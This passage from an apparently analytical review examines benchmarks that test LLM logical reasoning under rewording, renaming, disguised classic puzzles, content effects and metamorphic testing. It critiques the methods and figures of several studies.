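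The diagram also contains the answer. Liu and colleagues put the statement in question at or near the start of the checks. In the example above, the premises cannot all hold if Ben does not cook, so the first check shows that the label is True. With "and" in the rule, neither branch would lead straight to FALSE, and the label would be Unknown. Drawing the diagram therefore involves much of the reasoning a solver would carry out. Adding the diagram to the prompt as text raised Llama's accuracy on the mixed set only from 63.5% to 63.9%, so the models did not simply read the answer off. But the numerical version could still convey part of the answer, and a control that supplied only the solver's verdict would show how much.

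An encoder trained to group matching diagrams improved Qwen2.5-3B's score on the mixed set by 3.0 points, while one without this training improved it by only 0.5, so the extra parameters alone do not explain the gain. LoGIST also kept most of its benefit when Llama had to write the formulas itself, with accuracy falling from 66.8% to 65.6%. On FOLIO, GRPO training scored 65.0% with LoGIST and 62.1% without it, a difference of about six questions out of 203.

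### Heavy disguises

*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports average drops in score of 47% for GPT-4o, 27% for GPT-5 and 22% for o4-mini. These drops are relative to each model's original score, so GPT-4o's fall from 24% to 4% on one task counts as a drop of 83%. The averages cover four tasks, only one of which uses the laws of logic. The other three disguise family relationships, walking directions and number series, the last by replacing numbers with planet names or long computer codes.

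The published scores for prompts without worked examples give a different picture in percentage points:

| Model | Average relative drop | Average drop in points | Accuracy on the logic task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 18 | 86% → 74% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 21 | 98% → 56% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 16 | 92% → 68% |

GPT-4o has by far the largest relative drop but the smallest loss on the logic task, where GPT-5 loses 42 points. With an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-5 starts lower and falls less than it does without one, from 82% to 61%.

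To make the 272 logic questions, Borah and colleagues took premises from FOLIO, simplified them and told GPT-4o to apply at least four laws to each, nested inside one another. Several of the rewrites that they print are not equivalent to the originals:

- "Humans are mammals" becomes a denial that, if something is not an animal, some human is not a mammal. A conditional is false only when its if-part is true, so the new sentence also claims that something is not an animal. This addition is probably harmless.
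- One premise describes Diamond Mine as a wrestling stable formed in WWE. The rewrite denies that a contradiction would arise if Diamond Mine were not a stable or had not formed in WWE. Read as logic, this asserts that one of those two things is the case, which is the exact opposite of the original.
- In a question about the game *The Legend of Zelda*, selling over a million copies guarantees a place in a Top 10 list. In the rewrite, those sales are a necessity for a place. GPT-5 objected that meeting a necessary condition does not guarantee the place. Borah and colleagues count this as a failure to follow the direction of the rule, but it was the rewrite that had reversed it.

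The family puzzles have the same problem. In one, V points to a boy and calls him the son of the only son of V's grandfather, so the boy is V's brother. The rewrite replaces "grandfather" with "great-grandfather's only grandson", who is V's father, so the boy is now the son of V's father's only son. GPT-5 answered that he is V's son, which is right if V is male, but the gold label is still "brother".

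The theorem prover Prover9 checked the formulas, and two students checked the English. The students agreed closely, but they could have made the same mistakes. Borah and colleagues report human scores of up to 99% on both versions, which would be surprising if many labels were wrong. Still, without an audit of all 272 questions, we cannot tell how much of GPT-5's 42-point loss comes from faulty rewrites. The results for two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, also need checking, because their scores on the logic task are identical before and after rewriting under all three prompts, which looks more like a copying error than robustness.

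### Perfect scores that prove little

Bao and Fu (2026), in *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, found almost no effect from single laws. They trained BERT, Qwen2-1.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B, three small and now dated models, on 80 artificial problems. In the printed example, Anne is green or blue, and a chain of rules leads from either colour to the conclusions that she is cold, rough, young and nice. The test asks whether each of the four is true. The last column below shows what a program would score if it always answered True:

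| Change to the problem | BERT | Qwen2 | TinyLlama | Always True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One equivalence law (lowest of six) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Two to five laws together | 100% | 64.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Unnecessary rule deleted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Necessary rule deleted | 29.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25%, if one of the four still follows |
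| Contradictory fact added | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Bao and Fu interpret this as showing that the models are stable when rules are reworded but weak when evidence is missing or inconsistent. But every answer in their original example is True, and if the other training problems are similar, the models could have learned little more than to answer True. TinyLlama's scores nearly match those of the program in the last column. The contradictory problems are poor evidence in any case, because questions with contradictory premises have no correct label, yet the study labels all four statements False.

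Qwen2's 64.5% is the one large departure, and always answering True can't explain it, because that would have scored 100%. Combining several laws evidently made the model answer False more often. We can't tell from the score whether it applied the rules but made mistakes or just reacted to unfamiliar wording.

### Rewording the question

A test can also keep the premises and restate the question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* does this with 14,320 questions about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, given that Savir is probably going to be at the party, the model has to decide whether he might be. Ten of the 13 inference patterns are valid, and the other three are fallacies, such as concluding "probably" from "might". The benchmark was run on 29 models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set as low as possible.

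With affirmative questions, the wording made little difference. Accuracy across all models ranged from 67.6% to 71.4% for five forms such as "Is it true that …?" and "Does it follow that …?". Negating the question reverses the correct answer, and then the wording mattered far more:

| Negated question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Is it false that …? | 58.4% |
| Is it not probable that …? | 56.5% |
| Is it incorrect that …? | 56.0% |
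| Is it invalid to conclude that …? | 48.8% |
| Does it not follow that …? | 29.2% |

The benchmark also compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid". With the "not" phrasings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the opposite of the expected answer more than four times in five, whereas guessing would do so about half the time, which suggests that it was not simply confused. English speakers often use "Is it not correct that he might come?" to invite agreement, and then "yes" means that he might. If the model took the questions this way, most of its answers were right. The paper acknowledges this ambiguity, which also affects CRTBench's double negations, such as "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?".

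Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the models' poor results. The benchmark's main score is the lower of a model's accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose answer is no, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%, and the highest, Gemma 4 31B, scored 67.5%. Leaving out all the negated questions raised the number of models above 50% only to ten. Many models, especially the small ones, strongly favored one answer regardless of the question.

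### Why some drops are so much larger

The models alone cannot explain the differences between these studies, because OpenAI's o4-mini got 98% or more of the pairs right for each of the three laws in CRTBench but lost 24 points on Borah and colleagues' logic task. CRTBench usually makes one change to a question of two or three sentences. Borah and colleagues nested at least four changes in every premise, and some of the rewritten premises no longer meant the same thing as the originals.

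Liu and colleagues applied fewer laws to each rule, but their arguments have several steps, and misreading one rule can be enough to get the answer wrong. As with groups of five variants, a model with an independent 95% chance of reading each rule correctly has a 77% chance of reading all five correctly in a five-step argument. An error rate that looks minor in CRTBench could therefore lower accuracy by around 20 points on longer arguments, even if the model makes no new kind of error.

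Reasoning effort also affects the results. Higher effort cut GPT-5.4-mini's failures on contraposition from 27.6% to 5.5% of pairs, so the probability benchmark, which kept reasoning to a minimum, probably understates what its stronger models can do. But o3, which reasons before it answers, still changed its answer on more than a fifth of Liu and colleagues' mixed questions. Asking clearer English versions of those questions several times each would show how much of this inconsistency remains.

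## Renaming and swapping variables, names and predicates

A model that follows the logic should find renaming the easiest change of all, because every sentence keeps its form. But researchers rename different things, and some of what they do alters the gold label. The table applies four operations to the question about Ana and Ben:

| Operation | Example | What stays the same | Slip that spoils the item |
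|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming a constant | "Clara" for "Ana" everywhere | Every logical relation, and so the label | One "Ana" remains in the fact, and the label becomes Unknown |
| Renaming a predicate | "bored" for "tired" everywhere | Every logical relation, and so the label | The new word implies another word in the question |
| Replacing words with nonsense or letters | "If Ana is wuggish or daxy, Ben blicks. Ana is wuggish." | The same, but readers can't draw on what they know | The old label relied on unstated knowledge |
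| Role swap | Ana and Ben exchanged in the rule alone | The vocabulary and the form of each sentence | The relation is symmetric, as in "Ana is Ben's cousin", so the swap changes nothing |

Predicates need more care than names because their meanings can change the answer. Suppose the rule says that Ben cooks when Ana is tired and hungry, and the only fact is that she is tired. The label is Unknown. If "starving" replaces "tired", a solver still returns Unknown, but an English reader will assume that a starving person is hungry and answer True. Nonsense words avoid this problem, but they expose questions whose labels depend on unstated assumptions. The ProverQA question about Forest is labelled True, which is correct only if readers assume that Forest is a snake. With nonsense words, readers would have no reason to assume this, and the right answer would be Unknown.

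A new name must also not already appear in the question. Suppose the rule is about Ana but the fact says that Clara is tired, so the label is Unknown. Renaming Clara to "Ana" merges the two women and makes the label True. Merging never removes a consequence, because whatever follows about any two people also follows when they are the same person. But it can add consequences or create a contradiction, as when "Ana is tired" and "Ben is not tired" both become statements about Ben. Renaming variables can cause a similar error. "For every x there is a y such that x likes y" means that everyone likes someone. Replacing x with y throughout gives a formula that logicians read as "someone likes themselves".

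### Linda, Bob and the horses

The best-known renaming study starts from a puzzle that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Participants judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. People tend to choose the second option, but it cannot be more probable because it entails the first. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. It also appears in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset covering over 2,000 people. On a six-point scale of probability, those who saw "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" rated it 3.38 on average, while those who saw only "bank teller" rated it 2.43.

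A language model has probably met Linda many times in training and may know the answer without applying the rule. Jiang and colleagues looked for what they call token bias, a predictable shift in a model's answers when the wording changes and the logic does not. They tested nine models of 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and 8B, and Mistral Large. They made six kinds of change and applied McNemar's test to each. The table gives GPT-4o's flips with the simplest prompt tested, and the number of significant results over all models and prompts:

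| Change | Pairs | GPT-4o, right to wrong | GPT-4o, wrong to right | Significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting detail in the longer option becomes an irrelevant one | 400 | 5 | 360 | 51 of 54 |
| Worked example about Linda becomes one about Bob | 500 | 14 | 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Celebrity's name becomes an ordinary one | 100 | 3 | 19 | 19 of 54 |
| "All" and "some" reworded | 200 | 24 | 2 | 23 of 54 |
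| Premises attributed to respected institutions | 200 | 63 | 2 | 36 of 54 |
| Prompt names the fallacy | 800 | 8 | 262 | 36 of 36 |

The largest effect comes from changing a predicate. One question describes Kai, who is passionate about preserving his cultural heritage, and asks whether he is more likely to work in law enforcement, or to work in law enforcement and also take part in cultural preservation groups. GPT-4o usually chose the second option, which cannot be more likely than the first, but it usually answered correctly when the added activity was learning the ukulele. With three worked examples in the prompt, however, changing the predicate changed its answer in only one of 400 pairs.

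The result about Linda and Bob came to represent the study, and it is the hardest to interpret. The name changed in a worked example that preceded the question, but so did other details. Bob has a different biography (he is a cyclist who studied environmental science), and the correct, shorter option comes second in his example but first in Linda's. The procedure that generated the 500 questions also put the correct option first in at least 400 of them. Unless Jiang and colleagues shuffled the options later, a model that copied the position of the example's answer would do well after Linda's example and badly after Bob's. Llama 3 70B went from right to wrong in 253 pairs and from wrong to right in 18, a very large effect that can't be attributed to the name.

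The celebrity test is closer to a pure renaming. "Taylor Swift will embark on another tour" becomes "Lauren will embark on another tour", and the options are that her first show will flop, or that it will flop and be followed by a million ticket sales. Jiang and colleagues write that every test here was significant, but their table has only 19 significant results out of 54, one of them for GPT-4o. With only 100 pairs, the nonsignificant results don't rule out a modest effect.

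One test reworded "all" and "some", turning "All roses are flowers; some flowers fade quickly; therefore some roses fade quickly" into an argument that begins "Roses are flowers; a subset of flowers fade quickly". Three of the nine models, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet, showed no significant loss under any prompt. Claude 3 Sonnet improved when it reasoned step by step, with 20 gains and one loss, but the one-sided tests counted only losses. All of these arguments are invalid, so the right answer is always "no", and a rewording that makes a model more likely to say "yes" will look like a failure of logic even if the model never followed the logic. The attributions to bodies such as Bloomberg and MIT have the same weakness, and 20 of the 36 significant results there were improvements.

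The study's other famous example is a puzzle about finding the fastest three of 25 horses in as few races as possible, with only five horses per race and no stopwatch. When other animals, such as bunnies, replaced the horses, significantly more of GPT-4's and Claude's answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. That version only renames the animals, but another also changes the numbers to 36 animals and six per race. This makes it a different problem, because the usual method then takes eight races instead of seven. The printed puzzle also asks for the fastest three at the start and the top five at the end, so a model could answer one of these questions and be marked wrong because the other was intended.

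Many language models of 2024 did better when a problem resembled a famous one, and did worse when the irrelevant content was more distracting. Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models are "not yet genuine reasoners", which is a broader claim than the evidence supports.

### Later models on disguised classics

Newer models almost always solve the classic puzzles, so the classics are useless as tests and altered versions are more informative. In an example from *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o1 answered an altered Linda problem with the solution to the original. It explained why Linda is more likely to be just a bank teller, and acknowledged the alteration only by mentioning the "classic form" of the problem.

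In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4, Grok 4 and Qwen 3.5, well-known probability paradoxes and disguised versions of them, testing each model with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models scored close to perfect on the well-known versions, except for Simpson's paradox, and over 20% lower on average on the disguised ones. Stronger models sometimes recognised the original paradox, so the drop may understate how much they depend on recognition. But a disguise can also make a problem harder to read, which may account for part of the drop.

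One of their items separates the two possibilities better, because its correct answer is the reverse of the answer to the famous Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant should switch. In the altered version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host cannot tell from the other. The host opens another door and reveals the ordinary sheep. If the contestant had picked the special sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant had picked the car, the host would have revealed it only half the time. The special sheep is therefore twice as likely as the car to be behind the contestant's door, and the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch". Random mistakes could also produce that answer, but it is the one to expect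 from a model that matched the story to the original puzzle.

The starkest contrast comes from Jev, a commercial model that doesn't write text but picks from a list of options and gives probabilities. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) asked it the original Linda question 500 times and an adapted version with the same structure 500 times. Jev was right every time on the original and wrong every time on the adaptation, with an average confidence of about 95% in the wrong answer. Reversing the options did not change its choices. Because these results covered only two questions, the study also tested Jev on 30 conjunction tasks, where it broke the conjunction rule in 54% of 15,000 responses and its accuracy varied enormously between wordings. Jev is built for fast decisions, so a model that reasons at length before answering may well do better.

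### Renaming in satisfiability problems

Linda and Monty Hall are famous, which makes it difficult to change their wording without also changing how recognisable they are. Randomly generated problems don't have this drawback. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, used 2-SAT, a type of puzzle in which every condition joins at most two simple statements with an inclusive "or". The task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. Here is a small one about a party:

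1. Ana attends or Ben attends.
2. Ana doesn't attend or Clara attends.
3. Ben doesn't attend or Clara doesn't attend.

If Ana attends, condition 2 requires Clara to attend, and condition 3 then rules out Ben. That guest list meets all three conditions, so the puzzle is satisfiable. (Ben alone also works.) Adding two more conditions, "Ana doesn't attend or Ben attends" and "Ana attends or Ben doesn't attend", means that Ana and Ben must attend together or not at all. Condition 1 then requires both to attend, and condition 2 requires Clara. But condition 3 rules out Ben and Clara attending together, so the puzzle is now unsatisfiable.

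Each condition, or clause, is equivalent to a conditional. For example, "Ana or Ben" means the same as "if not Ana, then Ben". A conventional program can solve even a huge 2-SAT puzzle quickly by following these conditionals, so the amount of searching required can't explain a model's failure.

Es-sebbani and colleagues generated puzzles in several families and gave them to seven open models. The table shows results for three of the models on two of the families. In the first family, the conditionals form a loop that makes the puzzle unsatisfiable. In the second, pairs of clauses tie one person's attendance to another's, and the puzzle is always satisfiable. For the satisfiable puzzles, a model also had to supply an assignment, such as a guest list, that met every condition. Each figure is based on ten puzzles in six wordings.

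| Puzzle | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-Next-80B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable, 5 clauses: right verdict | 0% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Unsatisfiable, 50 clauses: right verdict | 11.7% | 81.7% | 56.7% |
| Satisfiable, 10 clauses: right verdict | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Satisfiable, 10 clauses: valid assignment | 1.7% | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable, 50 clauses: right verdict | 93.3% | 98.3% | 100% |
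| Satisfiable, 50 clauses: valid assignment | 0% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

All three models correctly judged every ten-clause satisfiable puzzle to be satisfiable, but Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, produced a valid assignment only once in 60 attempts. This is no better than chance. A ten-clause puzzle in this family has five ties, and a random assignment respects each tie half the time, so it succeeds on average once in 32 attempts. Llama also called 88.3% of all the unsatisfiable puzzles satisfiable, including every one with five clauses. It was evidently answering "satisfiable" to nearly every puzzle, which gives a perfect score on a family where that answer is always correct.

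The other two models can't have been guessing on the short puzzles. On the long ones, random guessing would almost never find a valid assignment, so even 8.3% takes more than guessing. Still, the models' correct verdicts on the long puzzles are poor evidence that they had solved them. Producing an assignment is harder than answering yes, because one mistake makes it invalid, but a program can check it instantly and a model can't get it right by preferring one label.

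The paper lists renaming among its changes but gives no separate score for it. The closest evidence comes from the six wordings, which turn the same clauses into statements about lettered propositions, party guests, team members, holders of a letter, lit rooms or open doors. This changes names and predicates together, and performance was similar in all six. When a language model rewrote each clause as a short passage of a detective, spy or heist story, accuracy fell by about 25 points. Some of that drop may have come from passages that no longer expressed the clause clearly, although an automatic check accepted most of them on the first attempt. Changing the words apparently made little difference as long as the "or" remained explicit.

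The order of the clauses affected performance more than the names did. Shuffling the clauses does not change the meaning, since all of them must be true at once, but it changed performance significantly in every family. It helped with the tied pairs, possibly because neighbouring clauses had led models to settle on part of an answer too early. In another family, moving a single important clause up or down the list made no significant difference.

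Es-sebbani and colleagues also made a 100-clause puzzle by repeating a 50-clause puzzle with new names. Anyone who noticed the repetition could solve one half and copy the solution across. The models found the doubled puzzle about as hard as one with 100 different clauses, and their written reasoning seldom mentioned the pattern. Solving both halves separately is logically valid, but missing the shortcut suggests that the models did not recognise the renamed structure.

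### When the content pulls against the logic

Party guests and lit rooms give no hint about the answer. Other content does, because people judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call the result a content effect. Consider two arguments adapted from Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*:

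- Every student reads, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays.
- Every student reads, and some readers are professors, so some students are professors.

Both arguments have the same invalid form, but people accept the one about essays much more readily. In a 1980s experiment that the paper cites, participants accepted invalid arguments 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

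Lampinen and colleagues gave newly written problems to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. On arguments like these, people and all the models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. For most of them, the main error was calling an argument valid because its conclusion sounded right. With nonsense words, people and models leaned slightly towards answering "valid" but kept some sensitivity to the logic.

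Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, repeated the comparison with 11 newer models on six datasets. On valid arguments, accuracy averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it did not. That average hides enormous differences. The next table covers only the valid arguments in a set of syllogisms, which are short arguments about "all" and "some". The last column gives the score when the researchers asked the model, in a separate message beforehand, whether the conclusion was factually true:

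| Model | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion | Unbelievable, asked about the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 28.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.7% | 42.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.5% | 49.3% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 91.7% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled, 70B) | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.8% |
| o3-mini | 89.7% | 89.7% | 92.4% |

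The two reasoning models, at the bottom, show almost no content effect. The extra message removed the effect for GPT-4o, so evidently the model could follow these arguments but the facts had interfered. The same message made Llama 3.1 8B considerably worse, and putting both questions into a single prompt did not help any model.

The gap is much smaller on CounterLogic, the benchmark that Joishy and colleagues built for the purpose. Their published scores average 75.6% for believable conclusions and 71.3% for unbelievable ones, and two of the 11 models did better on the unbelievable ones. Four of the six datasets had no believability labels, so the researchers used the models' own judgements of what was true. In one of those datasets, unbelievable cases outnumbered believable ones by about 15 to one. The overall 14-point gap is therefore a rough figure, and the syllogisms are better evidence.

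Testing only valid arguments also misses part of the effect when a model becomes more likely to reject odd conclusions, because the model loses points on valid arguments but gains them on invalid ones. A balanced set includes both valid and invalid arguments, each with believable and unbelievable conclusions. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that uses such a set of 960 syllogisms. The competition divides each system's accuracy by a penalty that grows with the content effect, so a system can't win by being accurate only where logic and belief agree.

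### People find abstract letters harder too

People can solve a logic problem about beer and fail the same problem about letters, so the same pattern in a model does not prove that it never understood the logic. In a task by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. When the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, many more of them correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

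Lampinen and colleagues required exactly two cards per answer, so a random choice is right one time in six. Overall, their human participants did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than the people. They also did better with realistic rules, though the advantage was only marginal for two of the models. In an earlier study that the paper cites, even mathematics students and academic mathematicians answered the arbitrary version correctly less than half the time.

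So a drop in performance on abstract letters doesn't by itself show that a model relies on a shortcut, unless we would say the same of mathematicians. But human difficulty with the task doesn't rule out a shortcut in models either. People and models may both be taking the shortcut of picking D and 3 because the rule mentions those two cards.

The direction of the errors is more informative than their number. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 87.9% of valid syllogisms with believable conclusions and 28.0% of those with unbelievable ones. The second figure is well below the 50% expected from guessing, in the direction that belief would favour. A model that was merely confused by odd content might drop towards 50%. When Joishy and colleagues replaced the nouns with random strings such as "nsjf" as a neutral comparison, accuracy was between its levels in the other two conditions, which suggests that familiar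 content helps when it agrees with the logic and hurts when it conflicts.

How hard the problem is for people also matters. Nearly everyone finds the card task hard. But if a model failed a one-step question because Ana and Ben had been renamed A and B, the failure couldn't be excused by saying that people make the same mistake. In the 2-SAT study, the wording with lettered propositions was no harder than the other wordings.

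### Role swaps

The opposite mistake is to ignore a change of names that matters. In the example about Ana and Ben, the names can be swapped or left alone in each of the three sentences (the rule, the fact and the question), which gives eight versions. The original and the version with the names swapped everywhere are labelled True, and the other six are labelled Unknown.

In 2020, RoBERTa failed every CheckList test built on such swaps. Later evidence is more encouraging but mostly indirect. Lampinen and colleagues reversed familiar relations, as in "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…", and offered the endings "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". People and models both did well, and neither was detectably less accurate when the premise was absurd or used nonsense words. However, if all the items resemble this one, a solver can get every answer right by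 choosing the ending with the opposite adjective, without keeping track of which thing is which.

In half of CounterLogic's items, Joishy and colleagues reversed the relation between two classes, so that "All siameses are cats" became "All cats are siameses". Reversing a true statement of this kind usually makes it false, so a lower score could come from the swap or from disbelief. Invented classes would separate the two effects, because neither "All wugs are daxes" nor its reverse conflicts with prior beliefs.

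The card task also contains a role swap. People who turn over the 3 treat "if D, then 3" as though it also meant "if 3, then D". The models in that study made this error less often than people did, but more often chose a card that doesn't match the rule's if-part, such as F.

None of these studies swaps two names in one sentence of a rule-based question, works out the new label, and scores models on the original and changed questions as a pair. Researchers could easily build such a test for the models of 2026, but they would have to balance the labels, because six of the eight versions of each question have the label Unknown.

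## Comparing the effects of different kinds of change

Separate studies can't show whether renaming harms a model more than restating a rule, because they use different models and questions. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues published *LGMT*, which applies many kinds of change to the same six models. Every change should preserve the gold label. Restating conclusions and renaming symbols caused the most disagreement, and rearranging premises caused the least. That ranking may depend as much on the quality of the altered sentences as on how well the models reason.

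### Testing without the correct answer

LGMT stands for logic-grounded metamorphic testing. Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering, where it helps when nobody knows what a program's output should be. It uses metamorphic relations, which are rules for how outputs must be related when inputs are related in a certain way. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives squaring as an example. A programmer may not know the square of some long number x, but does know that x² = (−x)². If the program returns different squares for x and −x, it has a fault.

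If two logic questions are equivalent, their answers must match, so the failure rate is the share of pairs that the model answers differently. Calculating it requires no gold labels, but a model that gives the same wrong answer to both questions still passes.

The relation holds exactly for numbers but is less reliable for sentences, because the altered sentence may not mean what it should or the question may have more than one right answer. Cho and colleagues tested 36 relations on three models, including GPT-4, and found failure rates from 0% to 80%. The 80% came from questions about how two things are related, where swapping the two should reverse the relationship. Many of these questions have several correct answers (David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity"), so a model could give two correct answers that did not match. A very high failure rate is therefore a reason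 to check the test for flaws before attributing the failures to the model.

### Twenty relations in four groups

Zhou and colleagues took questions from FOLIO, ProverQA and LogicNLI, another collection of logic questions with formulas. A program edited the formulas, and a language model translated the changed ones into English. This produced 76,298 pairs, from which the researchers sampled up to 200 for each relation, 3,091 in total. The examples below apply the relations to the question about Ana and Ben:

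| Group | Relations | Pairs | Example | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restated conclusions | 3 | 600 | "Ben cooks, or five times five equals one" | 33.78% |
| Renamed symbols | 2 | 400 | "a has property P" for "Ana is tired", with the same replacements everywhere | 33.06% |
| Equivalent formulas | 10 | 1,091 | "Ana is neither tired nor hungry, or Ben cooks" | 24.81% |
| Rearranged premises | 5 | 1,000 | "Ana is tired" stated twice | 16.33% |

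One of the ten equivalent-formula relations suited no question, so the results cover 19 relations. They mostly reflect FOLIO, which supplied 2,673 of the pairs, according to a later paper on the *LGMT* software. ProverQA supplied 325 and LogicNLI 93. Zhou and colleagues used 995 FOLIO questions, each in nearly three pairs on average, so the pairs are not independent.

The group averages hide large differences between individual relations:

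| Change | Average disagreement | Range over the six models |
|---|---|---|
| False statement added to the conclusion with "or" | 37.50% | 23.5% to 53.0% |
| Predicates renamed | 34.03% | 25.0% to 38.5% |
| Conclusion negated twice | 33.42% | 28.0% to 47.5% |
| Negations moved or cancelled within a formula | 32.25% | 27.5% to 37.0% |
| Names of things replaced | 32.08% | 28.5% to 35.5% |
| "If … then" rewritten with "or" | 26.50% | 25.0% to 28.5% |
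| Parts of an "and" or "or" reordered | 18.92% | 12.5% to 28.0% |
| Premise repeated | 15.92% | 12.5% to 20.0% |
| Irrelevant premise added | 14.83% | 8.5% to 21.5% |

Moving negations within a formula caused about as much disagreement as renaming, although its group, equivalent formulas, had a lower average. This is mainly because the group also includes mild changes, such as reordering the parts of an "or". A different selection of relations would have produced a different average.

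### Results by model and prompt

When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but gave no worked examples, disagreement ranged from 20.84% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29.44% for DeepSeek Reasoner. GPT-5.2 answered 73.34% of the original questions correctly, but got both versions right in only 56.84% of pairs.

GPT-5.2 went from right to wrong in 16.5% of pairs, but this is not the same as a 16.5-point fall in accuracy on the altered questions. In another 10.3% of pairs, its original answer was wrong and its second answer was different. Some of those second answers must have been right unless it switched from one wrong label to the other every time. Its accuracy on the altered questions was therefore between 56.8% and 67.1%. If the model's answers varied, the share of pairs with two right answers would be lower than its accuracy even if it were asked the original questions twice.

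Every pair ends in two right answers, the same wrong answer twice, or a disagreement. The table shows how these shares changed when the prompt included worked examples:

| Model | Both right | Same wrong answer twice | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.8% → 63.2% | 16.4% → 18.2% | 26.8% → 18.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.0% → 69.9% | 18.2% → 12.9% | 20.8% → 17.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.4% → 58.6% | 22.2% → 18.3% | 25.4% → 23.1% |
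| DeepSeek Chat | 55.6% → 58.9% | 19.6% → 15.1% | 24.7% → 26.0% |
| o4-mini | 56.2% → 67.6% | 21.7% → 10.6% | 22.1% → 21.8% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 56.7% → 69.8% | 13.8% → 9.8% | 29.4% → 20.4% |

Worked examples helped all six models get both versions right more often, but the disagreement rate doesn't fully reflect this improvement. For o4-mini, the rate hardly changed, even though the share of pairs in which the model got both versions right rose by 11 percentage points.

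The disagreement rate can rise even as a model improves. Without worked examples, asking DeepSeek Reasoner to reason step by step raised its disagreement rate from 20.7% to 29.4%. The share of pairs with two right answers also rose, from 49.9% to 56.7%, while the share with the same wrong answer twice fell from 29.4% to 13.8%. Zhou and colleagues treat such increases in disagreement as a sign that longer reasoning adds instability, but here disagreement rose because the model repeated the same wrong answer less often.

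### How much disagreement needs no explanation from logic

Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often answers change when a model is given the same question again. They set the temperature to zero where they could and assumed that this removed random variation, which it often does not. When Cho and colleagues took 99,099 pairs that had failed once and ran them nine more times, only 28% failed all ten times.

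The rate for a repeated premise can roughly substitute for the missing baseline. Stating "Ana is tired" twice adds no information and rewords nothing, yet the models changed their answers in 15.92% of such pairs. Some of these changes may be reactions to the repetition, but many could be ordinary variation. If general instability accounts for around 15 points of every figure, restated conclusions add about 19 points, renaming about 18 and equivalent formulas about 10.

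Subtracting each model's rate of inconsistent answers for rearranged premises also changes the comparison between models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave inconsistent answers on 10.6% of those pairs and DeepSeek Reasoner on 21.9%. Relative to these baselines, restating the conclusion adds 19 percentage points for Claude and 18 for DeepSeek Reasoner, while renaming adds 21 for Claude and 15 for DeepSeek Reasoner. Claude's lower overall rate therefore seems to come from generally steadier answers, not from better handling of these changes. This comparison is only approximate because the groups contain different questions.

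Zhou and colleagues do not report GPT-5.2's reasoning effort, but we can infer it from their temperature setting. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model's default effort is "none", and a request that sets the temperature at any higher effort returns an error. GPT-5.2 must therefore have run without its built-in reasoning, and could reason only in the text of its answer. In Jiang and Zhai's test, high effort almost eliminated the disagreements of GPT-5.4, a later model, so GPT-5.2's 26.76% is a poor guide to what it could do at higher effort. None of the six models is among the leading ones of late 2026.

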